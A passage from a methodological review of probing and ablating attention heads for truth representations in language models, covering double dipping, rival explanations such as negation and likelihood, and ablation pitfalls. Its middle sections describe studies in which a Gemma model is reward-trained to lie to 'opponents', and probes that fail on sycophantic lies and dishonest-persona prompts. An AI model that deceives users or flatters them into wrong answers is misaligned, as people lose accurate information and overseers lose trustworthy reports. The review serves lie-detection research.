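*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions how natural control tasks are and objects that they can be trivial. A lookup table with no learned weights solves Hewitt and Liang's version by returning the label that a word had in the training set, or the most common label for a new word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what the results mean. Its experiments repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially. It should have stayed the same if it depended only on the probe. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the model encodes individual words very well, not necessarily that the probe is too powerful.

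High selectivity also doesn't show that a probe follows truth. A probe that separated true from false statements by negation or length would still be highly selective, because it would fail to predict the control task's random labels. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore overrates high selectivity when it says this indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

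### Choosing heads and measuring them on separate data

Brain imaging has the same selection problem on a larger scale. A scan measures activity in about 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers often analyse only those that respond to the experiment. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call it "double dipping" when researchers use the same data to select voxels and to measure the effect.

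Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the danger with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first picked voxels that differed between any two conditions, using all the scans, including those they would later use for testing. Then they trained a decoder on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. In two-way choices, the decoder identified both the kind of object and the task more than 90% of the time. The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected the voxels using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the task.

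Of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this kind. The distortion could be small or affect only a side result, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong. Li and colleagues' 83.3% is exaggerated by only a percentage point or two.

Double dipping does more harm when researchers compare conditions. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in condition D, and then compared A with B on the same data. The region appeared to respond significantly more to A in 20 of 100 runs, when a valid test would give about 5. Similarly, if a researcher picks the ten heads with the best scores on statements about cities, and then compares these scores with the same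 heads' scores on statements about numbers, the heads will seem to specialize in cities even if they are equally good at both.

Circularity can also come from the probe. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate how hard a math problem is. They then looked for heads in the last layer whose output raised that estimate for hard problems or lowered it for easy ones. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they doubled the output of the "hard" heads and cut that of the "easy" heads to a tenth. For problems with a labeled difficulty of 3, the probe's estimate rose from 2.7 to 3.8. This is weak evidence, because they had selected the heads for their effect on the same probe.

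Lee and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, with separate problems for training the probe, choosing the heads and evaluating them. The evaluation used a new probe that had played no part in the choice. When they adjusted the heads to make problems look easier, the new probe's estimate changed as follows:

| Model | Selected heads | Random heads | Heads with outputs of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
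| Qwen | −0.135 | −0.370 | −0.158 |
| DeepSeek (distilled) | −0.653 | −0.073 | +0.537 |
| Llama | −0.273 | +0.010 | −0.056 |

The selected heads stood out in the DeepSeek and Llama models, but in Qwen the random heads had almost three times as much effect as the selected ones. When Lee and colleagues tried to make problems look harder in Qwen and DeepSeek, the heads with outputs of similar size had more effect in the expected direction than the selected heads. In Llama, only the selected heads raised the estimate, by only 0.003. The first experiment would have looked like a clear success without the separate data and the control heads.

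To test candidate truth heads, researchers can train the probes on one set of questions, rank the heads on another, and report accuracy on a third. They can also avoid selecting heads by reporting results for all 1,024 and correcting for the number of tests. With that correction, a head tested on 1,184 independent pairs would need an accuracy of about 62% to beat always answering "false".

### When hundreds of heads are perfect

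Clean data do not help if the probing task is too easy. Cai and colleagues applied Li and colleagues' method of choosing heads to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,152 heads, to make it follow five rules without mentioning them in the prompt: write in lowercase, use a single sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, and end with the exact words "Hope this helps!" To train the probes, they compared 100 questions on their own with the same questions followed by an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They recorded each head's activity just before the model began its answer.

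On a validation set of 40 examples, the median head scored 100% on each of the five tasks. Between 643 and 745 heads scored 100%, depending on the task, but only 48 could be selected, so the selection depended on the rule for breaking ties.

An uninformative head would get all 40 examples right about once in a trillion tries, so the heads did carry information about the prompt. But only one kind of prompt contained an extra instruction, and a probe could detect the extra words without detecting what makes the model obey them. Cai and colleagues consider this shortcut plausible but note that they cannot tell from their results which cue, if any, the probes used.

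For the rule about ending with "Hope this helps!", probes on 650 heads had perfect accuracy, yet steering the chosen 48 heads produced acceptable answers with that ending 0.0% of the time. This result is weak evidence about the choice of heads, because every other steering method that Cai and colleagues tried also scored 0% on this rule. Writing in lowercase is a better test. Probes on 745 heads had perfect accuracy for that rule, and steering the chosen heads again scored 0%, but methods that steered the residual stream succeeded 82% to 89.5% of the time. The model could therefore be steered into lowercase, but perfect probe accuracy had not led the researchers to heads that could do it.

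Heads' scores on TruthfulQA range from chance to 83.3%, so ties are not a problem there. They could be a problem for simple statements about cities, on which Poulis and colleagues' residual-stream probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. Rankings of heads on such statements should include every head's score, because a top-ten list looks the same whether ten heads are perfect or 700. Cai and colleagues suggest using harder examples without giveaway cues, and choosing heads by the effect of intervening on them, measured on held-out data.

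### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Neuroscientists have argued over how much successful decoding reveals about the brain. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticize what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that if researchers can decode some information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. The usual defence is that a linear classifier only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, roughly as a neuron does, so if it can extract the information, the next brain area should be able to extract it too.

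Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are simple but "informationally greedy", because they exploit any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain does not use. Visual motion is the clearest example. Most cells in visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of the cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study that they cite, decoders identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Ranking brain areas by decoding accuracy, as Li and colleagues ranked heads, would therefore have wrongly picked V1 as the area more specialized for motion.

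Poor decoding can also mislead. In one part of the macaque brain, recordings from single neurons contain strong information about whose face the animal is seeing, but decoders fail to find it in brain scans. If a linear probe on a head performs at chance, the head might still carry information about truth in a form that linear probes can't read.

Part of this critique applies only to brain scans. A voxel combines the activity of many neurons, and a decoder may use patterns created by this mixing that no neuron receives. A probe on an attention head reads the exact numbers that the model passes on. But the problem of greed still applies, because the probe can use any direction among those 128 numbers, and later layers may ignore the one it finds.

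Kriegeskorte and Douglas offer the best defence of decoding, which rests on a modest claim. If a linear decoder works on independent data, the information is present in a format that a downstream neuron could read in a single step, provided it receives enough of the inputs. This is a substantial finding because information can also be present in a form that a linear decoder can't read. The retina's signals contain all the information the brain gets from a picture about whether it shows a cat or a dog, but no weighted sum of those signals would sort new pictures reliably. They accept that decoding reveals the products of the brain's computation but not the process.

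This defence works better for transformers than for brains. Every head in a later layer first takes weighted sums of the residual stream, so it could in principle pick out a direction that a linear probe has found, unless other components have overwritten it. A probe that predicts the labels well on new questions therefore supports the claim that a head carries information about them in a form that later components could use, but it doesn't show whether any of them do.

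Ritchie and colleagues think that decoding can support claims about representation if the structure of the activity also predicts behaviour in a psychologically plausible way. In *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015) compared brain recordings with the time people took to categorize objects. People responded faster to objects that evoked brain activity further from the decoder's boundary between categories. We would expect this if distance from the boundary measured the strength of the evidence people use to decide.

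A similar test is possible for a candidate truth head. The weighted sum $\langle \theta, x \rangle$ measures how far a statement lies from the probe's boundary, and the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" measures its confidence. If the model relies on the head, the two should correlate among the true statements alone and among the false statements alone. Across the whole set, they would correlate whenever the probe and the model were both usually right, even if the model did not rely on the head. Even a strong correlation within each group could have a common cause. For example, an unfamiliar town could bring a statement closer to the probe's boundary and also make the model less confident, without the head influencing the verdict.

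## Excluding the other properties that could explain the separation

If a head's probe predicts the labels of new questions, beats the best score that chance would produce, and fails on random labels, then the head's output carries information about the labels. But the probe may still be detecting another property that matched the labels on every statement the researchers used. To rule this out, they need statements on which truth and that property differ.

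### How a rival property produces a perfect probe

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* compares the problem to a known failure of image classifiers. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a classifier can score perfectly by detecting the type of ground. It may label a cow on sand as a camel, but testing it on more photographs with the same pairing of animal and ground would not reveal the mistake. Truth probes are especially prone to this problem because truth coincides with so many other properties in the undisputed statements researchers train them on.

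The remedy is to combine truth and the rival in every possible way. In simple sentences about cities, one rival is whether the city and the country belong together. The word "not" separates this property from truth:

| | City and country match | City and country do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | "Paris is in France" (true) | "Paris is in Canada" (false) |
| With "not" | "Paris is not in France" (false) | "Paris is not in Canada" (true) |

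A probe trained only on sentences without "not" could be following either truth or the match between subject and predicate. Its AUROC on sentences with "not" will be near 1 if it follows truth, near 0 if it follows the match, and near 0.5 if it follows something unrelated to both. This test shows only what that probe follows. To find out whether a head's output carries truth separately from the match, researchers should train a new probe on true and false sentences, both with and without "not". A head can pass this second test even if the first probe was following the match.

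Passing it is a substantial result, because a linear probe cannot do so by reading the match and the negation as two separate signals. Let $m$ be 1 if the city and country match and 0 otherwise, and let $n$ be 1 if the sentence contains "not". The sentence is true when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe on these two numbers computes $w_m m + w_n n + b$, which has to be positive for true sentences and negative for false ones:

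$$w_m + b > 0, \quad w_n + b > 0, \quad b < 0, \quad w_m + w_n + b < 0$$

Adding the two conditions for true sentences gives $w_m + w_n + 2b > 0$, while adding the two for false sentences gives $w_m + w_n + 2b < 0$, so no weights satisfy both. If a linear probe correctly classifies all four kinds of sentence, the model must already have combined the match with the negation.

### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann found an early example, a drop in accuracy on negated sentences. Their probes were small neural networks that read the activations of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At layer 56 of 60, accuracy was 82.1% on new scientific facts and 37.3% on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Even after training on the plain versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies, the probes' accuracy on the negated facts was only 56.8%.

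About half of the negated facts were true. A probe that tracked "true and contains no negation" would label every negated fact false and be right about 50% of the time, whereas a probe that tracked only whether the parts of the sentence belong together would be wrong almost every time. The observed accuracy of 37.3% lies between these predictions, so neither property alone explains the result.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation with two directions, which Poulis and colleagues later tested in every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A general direction $t_G$ separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ separates plain statements correctly and negated ones the wrong way round, which is exactly what a signal for the match would do. The average difference between true and false statements is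 then

$$t_G + t_P \ \text{ for plain statements}, \qquad t_G - t_P \ \text{ for negated statements}$$

If a probe's weights follow the difference for plain statements, its average score for true negated statements exceeds that for false ones by

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

The probe therefore ranks negated statements backwards wherever the polarity-dependent part is larger, and correctly wherever the general part is larger.

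Poulis and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The probes' AUROC on negated statements was near 0 in layers 4 to 10. Within that range, at layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the only layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed, each direction explained about 33%. By the middle layers, where the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction pattern reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth directions. A perfect score on plain city sentences is therefore poor evidence that a head in an early layer encodes truth.

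In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on negated statements and found that these separated true from false just as well as before. They concluded that the earlier failures came from the trained probes, not from the model's representations. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because when every statement in a set contains a negation, a statement is true exactly when its terms do not match. A new probe can therefore succeed by detecting the match and reversing the sign. Only a set that mixes plain and negated statements can exclude this explanation.

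*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traced attention heads that support the original answer to a prompt and found that they attend less to the answer's tokens when the prompt contains a negation. The reduction can be too small to change the model's answer. The output of such a head would reflect support for an answer, weakened by the negation, and could correlate with truth even though the model had not yet computed whether the statement was true.

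### Counting and arithmetic

A probe that handles negation may still fail on statements that take several steps to check. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" is true, but checking it requires counting as well as knowing where each city is. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain city sentences at layer 25 generalized well to negated sentences and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but much less well to counts over five or six cities.

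Training on easier counts did not help. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model can check "exactly 2 of the following" for a list of two by comparing the cities one at a time, without counting, and the probes' accuracy began to drop at lists of three. Similarly, probes trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three.

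The probes may fail because they track whether individual facts are true, which is a rival property when the task is to count them. They may also fail because the model has not worked out the count by the end of the sentence. The score of 0.82 shows that some information about the correct count is present, so the model's inability to count can't explain the whole failure. But Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, and their harder sentences were also longer. Testing only counts that the model gets right when asked would give a clearer result.

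The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a simple city statement, the direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic generalized only weakly to city statements without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. A claim about a truth head should therefore specify the prompt as well as the statements.

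### The prescribed answer

If a prompt ends with "This statement is:", the model is supposed to answer "TRUE" for every true statement and "FALSE" for every false one. A probe trained on such prompts could track this expected answer instead of truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this possibility with a game. The system prompt tells the model whether a flag is 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or an opponent and asks for the flag's value. The model should tell allies the truth and opponents the reverse, using a letter code that changes on every trial so that no letter stands for a fixed answer.

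For allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are identical. Training a probe on allies to predict either one gives the same probe, because the activations and the labels are the same. For opponents, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Take a random opponent trial in which the flag is 1, with probe score $s_1$, and another in which it is 0, with score $s_0$. Counting ties as half, the probe's AUROC as a detector of truth is

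$$A_{\text{truth}} = \Pr(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_1 = s_0)$$

When the flag is 0 the prescribed answer is 1, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is

$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = \Pr(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_1 = s_0)$$

One of the two scores must be higher or they must tie, so the probabilities add up to 1 and

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with rewards until it lied to opponents every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on opponent trials, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on both allies and opponents recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The new probe could not have recovered the truth by combining separate representations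 of the prescribed answer and the user's role, for the same reason that no linear probe can combine match and negation.

The equation fixes only the sum of the two AUROCs, so it takes an experiment to find out which property a probe follows outside its training data. In two models that gave opponents the same answer regardless of the flag's value, probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

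Retraining a probe for each condition can also make a difference between probes look like a change inside the model. Jayabahu gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 15 different instructions about deceiving opponents, trained a probe on ally trials under one of them, and applied this frozen probe to the other 14. Its AUROC for truth on opponent trials stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while probes retrained on ally trials under each instruction ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under the instruction with the largest gap, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same opponent trials, though both had been perfect on new ally trials. The activations were the same, so the difference came entirely from the probes.

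A retrained probe is sometimes a better choice than a frozen one. In a variant where the model had to work out the flag's value by comparing the lengths of two queues, frozen probes from the original game fell as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma model, while retrained ones reached 1.000.

Jayabahu states several limits. The probes trained on both roles had about twice as many examples as those trained on allies, so the improvement may not come only from separating the labels. Training them also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have. Most importantly, the flag's value appears in the prompt, so the successful probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. The variant with queues partly addresses this concern, because a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later, as expected if the model had to compute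 the answer. But no model in that variant learned to deceive reliably. The probe's success also does not show that the model uses the information. Steering the reward-trained Gemma model along the new probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

A head might also separate statements by the answer the model actually gives, which is the same as the prescribed answer if the model never makes a mistake. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on the first turn of a conversation with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and froze it. In later turns, after the user had spoken again, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. Tests of a candidate truth head should therefore include statements the model gets wrong and instructions to give the opposite verdict.

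### Likelihood and familiar wording

Language models learn by predicting text, so the likelihood of a statement is an obvious alternative explanation for the separation. Von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset in which true statements are less likely than false ones. They built two more that similarly oppose truth to agreement with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and to compliance with instructions. A probe that scores well on ordinary statements but badly on one of these datasets probably relies on the property that dataset reverses.

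Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing experiments also hold truth fixed while varying another property, in this case whether a character would have accepted the statement. For each of 15 characters, they wrote falsehoods that the character would have accepted and others on the same topics that the character would have rejected. When they prompted or trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play these characters, probe scores shifted in favour of the accepted falsehoods for all 15, so the probe was sensitive to something besides truth.

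The probe's scores still depended on truth when the character's opinion was the same. After training, falsehoods that the characters would have accepted averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), while truths they would have accepted averaged 0.86. Training had added only 0.05 to the falsehoods' average, so it must have been about 0.38 before. The probe apparently scored claims that educated people once believed as partly true even before any role-playing. This could be because the claims are plausible or because many old books repeat them.

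Haller and colleagues examined familiarity by changing how statements looked while trying to keep their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like the Star Wars character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which is high when the model finds the next tokens hard to predict. For a text of tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

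$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Haller and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes on ten models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but it fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the statements more surprising. Translation also lowered AUROC, even though it did not measurably raise perplexity. On exam questions, AUROC fell about as steeply for the questions the model answered correctly in their original form as for the full set. They conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and depends on how closely a statement resembles their training text.

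This does not show that the probes used resemblance to tell true from false. The changes affected true and false statements alike, and Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each changed set, so all the statements in a set were about equally unfamiliar. The model may have processed garbled sentences less well. Its own true-or-false answers deteriorated faster than the linear probes did, which supports this explanation. A direct test of whether familiarity explains the separation would compare familiar false statements with unfamiliar true ones.

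*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how a truth signal could arise without differences in style. Its models were trained on an artificial world in which every subject has one correct attribute. Each training example gives two subjects with their attributes, and in a small share of examples random attributes replace the correct ones. The two halves of an example tend to be true or false together, so a model that works out whether the first half is true can predict the second half better. True and false examples became linearly separable in these models, even though the false ones were written in the same style. Familiarity could still explain the separation, because each correct pairing of subject and attribute occurs far more often than any particular false one.

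### Context

The sentences before a statement can also change a probe's score. Some of this change is appropriate, since "The children are wet" becomes more likely once we have read that they are playing in water. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) compared relevant premises like this one with unrelated premises and with strings of random characters.

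One test gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model school science questions with proposed answers. A linear probe trained without premises gave the answers an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. Relevant premises raised the average to 0.78 for answers they supported and lowered it to 0.24 for answers they contradicted. However, random characters changed the probability about as much as a relevant premise did, and unrelated facts changed it about 90% as much. With probes trained on examples that included premises, the effect of random characters fell to about half that of relevant premises. A large part of the change in probability therefore had nothing to do with evidence for the answer.

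Schouten and colleagues also shifted a premise's activations along the truth direction in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Shifting them towards falsity lowered the probability of answers the premise supported by up to about ten percentage points and raised the probability of answers it contradicted. This suggests that the direction plays some part in inference. But they measured the answers' probability along the same direction they had used to shift the premise, so the result does not show that the model itself classified the answers differently.

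Researchers can run the same check on a candidate truth head by placing random text and unrelated facts before each statement. If the head's score reflects whether the statement is true, the added text should barely change it.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Excluding rivals one at a time leaves open how far a truth direction generalizes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this more broadly, with five kinds of statement:

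| Kind of truth | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

Linear probes trained on the residual stream of a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model reached an AUROC above 0.95 within each of the five kinds of examples, and probes trained on any one kind generalized well to the others. These results are evidence against many explanations based on surface features, but they also make literal truth a less exact description of what the probes detect. A claim that Frodo carried something is not literally true, because he is fictional, and the ethical examples are labeled for right conduct. A probe that works on all five kinds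 may be detecting something like what a sensible, well-informed speaker would accept.

The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. A case counted as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and as honest if it kept its own. These labels mark whether the model was honest, not whether its answer was true, because a model that was wrong at first could switch to a correct answer and still be counted as lying.

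For the other kind, Ying and colleagues prompted the model with "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They counted true statements as lies because the user would then expect falsehoods. With these labels, a probe that followed literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC near 0. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes followed neither literal truth nor the user's expectation consistently in this setting. A probe trained on this set reached only about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, as one might expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

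A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists, but the probe can't be detecting literal truth, because it ranks true statements above false ones in most sets and below them in the set with the dishonest persona. It may be detecting something closer to whether a statement suits the situation.

### Comparing and removing truth directions

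Ying and colleagues also asked whether the angle between two probes' directions predicts how well one works on the other's data. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats every direction in activation space equally, even those along which the activations hardly vary. They instead weighted it by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data, following a similar correction that neuroscientists use to compare patterns of brain activity:

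$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure accounted for 98% of the variance in how well probes generalized, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The result is less surprising because the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates the test statements well, a second probe that gives them similar scores must separate them too. The measure therefore does not show which property either probe tracks.

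*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on average across 16 models, the directions for "is true" and "is false" were not exact opposites, and concluded that models encode truth and falsehood as related but distinct properties. But directions along which the activations hardly vary could partly explain why the two aren't exact opposites, which is a reason for caution about claims that rest on ordinary angles.

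To look for narrower directions, Ying and colleagues removed from the activations the directions that worked across all the sets, then those shared by smaller groups of sets. New probes could still separate true from false statements of a single kind with high accuracy, but they were near chance on the other kinds. In another experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to recognize one kind of truth and retrained probes on the rest. The retrained probes remained perfect on their own kind but fell to chance on the erased one. They generalized to some of the remaining kinds and failed completely on others. Different kinds of truth therefore have partly overlapping sets of directions.

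They also tested whether the directions affect behaviour by steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, and they had little effect where the model already preferred the wrong answer.

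These effects are small. The comparison may favour the specific directions, because many of them came from factual statements similar to the test questions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic answers. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one.

### Many notions of truth or a general one

These results could have two explanations. A model may have many notions of truth, so that researchers find a different one with each kind of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann's failures on negation and Poulis and colleagues' failures on counting fit this explanation, as do the directions that work for only one kind of truth. Alternatively, the model may have a general notion of truth that probes miss when their training data are too narrow. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) favour this second explanation in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside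 LLMs*. They found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets generalized much better.

Ying and colleagues argue that both readings are partly right, because general and specific directions can exist in the same activations. They point out that a probe can fail to generalize even when a general direction exists, because a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of general and specific directions, and the specific ones may dominate.

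The success of joint training is weaker evidence for a general notion than it seems. Suppose that a model had a completely separate truth direction $d_k$ for each of ten subjects, and that none of these directions varied outside its own subject. A probe with the weights

$$w = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{10}$$

would then sort the statements in all ten subjects, even though the model had no general notion of truth. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest such a mixture as one explanation of why the general direction was poor at steering. A better test is to train on nine subjects and check the probe on the tenth. The separate directions would give chance results there, whereas a general direction would still work. Liu, Chen and colleagues' results on other datasets are therefore better evidence for a general notion than joint training on its own.

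Training can also change how general a direction is, so a result about one version of a model may not hold for another. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they were made from. In a 70-billion-parameter base model, probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

On balance, the evidence favours a fairly general truth signal for simple statements in the middle layers, where probes generalize across negation, conjunction and several kinds of truth. It does not show that the signal extends to multi-step reasoning or to the honesty of the model's own answers. It also does not establish that any attention head carries the signal, because most of these probes read the residual stream rather than individual heads. Ten heads could each track truth in a different subject, and their summed outputs would still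 give the residual stream a direction that separates true from false statements in all ten subjects. Researchers therefore need to repeat these tests on a head's own output before calling that head truthful.

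## Removing heads and interpreting the damage

If a head passes all these tests, its output carries information about truth that negation, likelihood and the prescribed answer cannot explain, but the model might not use that information. The most direct way to find out whether the model needs the head is to remove it and see whether the verdicts get worse. The result depends on what the researcher puts in the head's place, how they measure the damage, and which other removals they compare it with.

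### Zeros, averages and borrowed outputs

We can split a head's output on a statement $x$ into its average over a reference set of statements and a part that varies from one statement to the next:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to explain how two ablation methods differ. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation, another common method, replaces the head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen input $x'$.

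| Method | What later layers receive | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Zero is a neutral value for this head |
| Mean | $\mu$ | The average is neutral, which requires a balanced reference set |
| Resample | $\mu + \delta(x')$ | The borrowed outputs carry no relevant information on average |

Only $\delta(x)$ can carry information about whether a statement is true, because $\mu$ is the same for every statement. But $\mu$ was present throughout training, and later layers may rely on it as a fixed offset. Zero ablation removes $\mu$ as well, so it can harm the model even if the head carries no information about truth.

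Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. They pair each statement $x$ with a partner $x'$ that has the opposite truth value and otherwise the same wording. If a component's activation is $a(x)$ on one and $a(x')$ on the other, and an ablation replaces it with the value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

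A dose of 1 leaves the activations unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the paired true and false statements, and −1 swaps their activations.

For example, suppose that a component has an activation of 5 on "The city of Paris is in France" and 3 on "The city of Paris is in Canada". Replacing both with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0. Replacing both with zero gives the true statement a dose of −4, far beyond a swap with its partner, and the false statement a dose of 4. If later layers treat low values as a sign of falsity, the model will answer "FALSE" to both. Its accuracy falls to 50%, and a researcher might conclude that the model has lost its information about truth, when the ablation has actually given later layers a strong signal that every statement is false. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false statements would reveal the problem.

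The choice between zeros and averages does not always matter this much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs for grade-school math problems. Performance on those problems fell by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages, compared with about 6% for five random heads.

### An audit of ablation in GPT-2

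Removing a head also depends on putting the replacement value in the right place. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for zeroing single heads and tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In each layer, GPT-2 joins the 12 heads' short vectors into one and multiplies it by an output matrix, which spreads each head's contribution across the whole residual stream. To remove a head, a program must zero its vector before this multiplication. The audited program instead zeroed a twelfth of the numbers after the multiplication. Each of those numbers mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so the program removed a little of every head and left most of the intended head's contribution in place.

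Huang compared the faulty method with a corrected one on a copying task. The model reads four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the methods shared none of their five most important heads. The faulty program still produced a ranking, so a reader would not have noticed the error from its results. Huang's corrected code includes automatic checks that it zeroes the chosen head's vector and leaves the others unchanged.

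Accuracy can also hide the damage from removing a head. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0% of a set of simple additions. Removing a head can't lower a score of 0%, and a score near 100% can stay the same despite a large loss of confidence. For instance, if removing a head lowers the probability of the correct verdict on a city statement from 98% to 88%, the model still gives the correct verdict. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes even when the model's choice stays the same.

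The five heads with the largest effects were chosen using half of the 200 copying examples, and their effects were measured on the other half. On this held-out half, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. In 1,000 draws of each kind, no set of five control heads had as large an effect as the selected five. The selected heads therefore have a real effect on copying, much larger than that of an arbitrary head.

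The damage may not be specific to copying. Removing the five heads hurt copying by only 0.139 nats more than it hurt addition, which it hurt by about 0.27 nats. About 8% of randomly drawn sets of heads showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result, and the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, removing the selected heads did hurt copying more than addition (p = 0.001).

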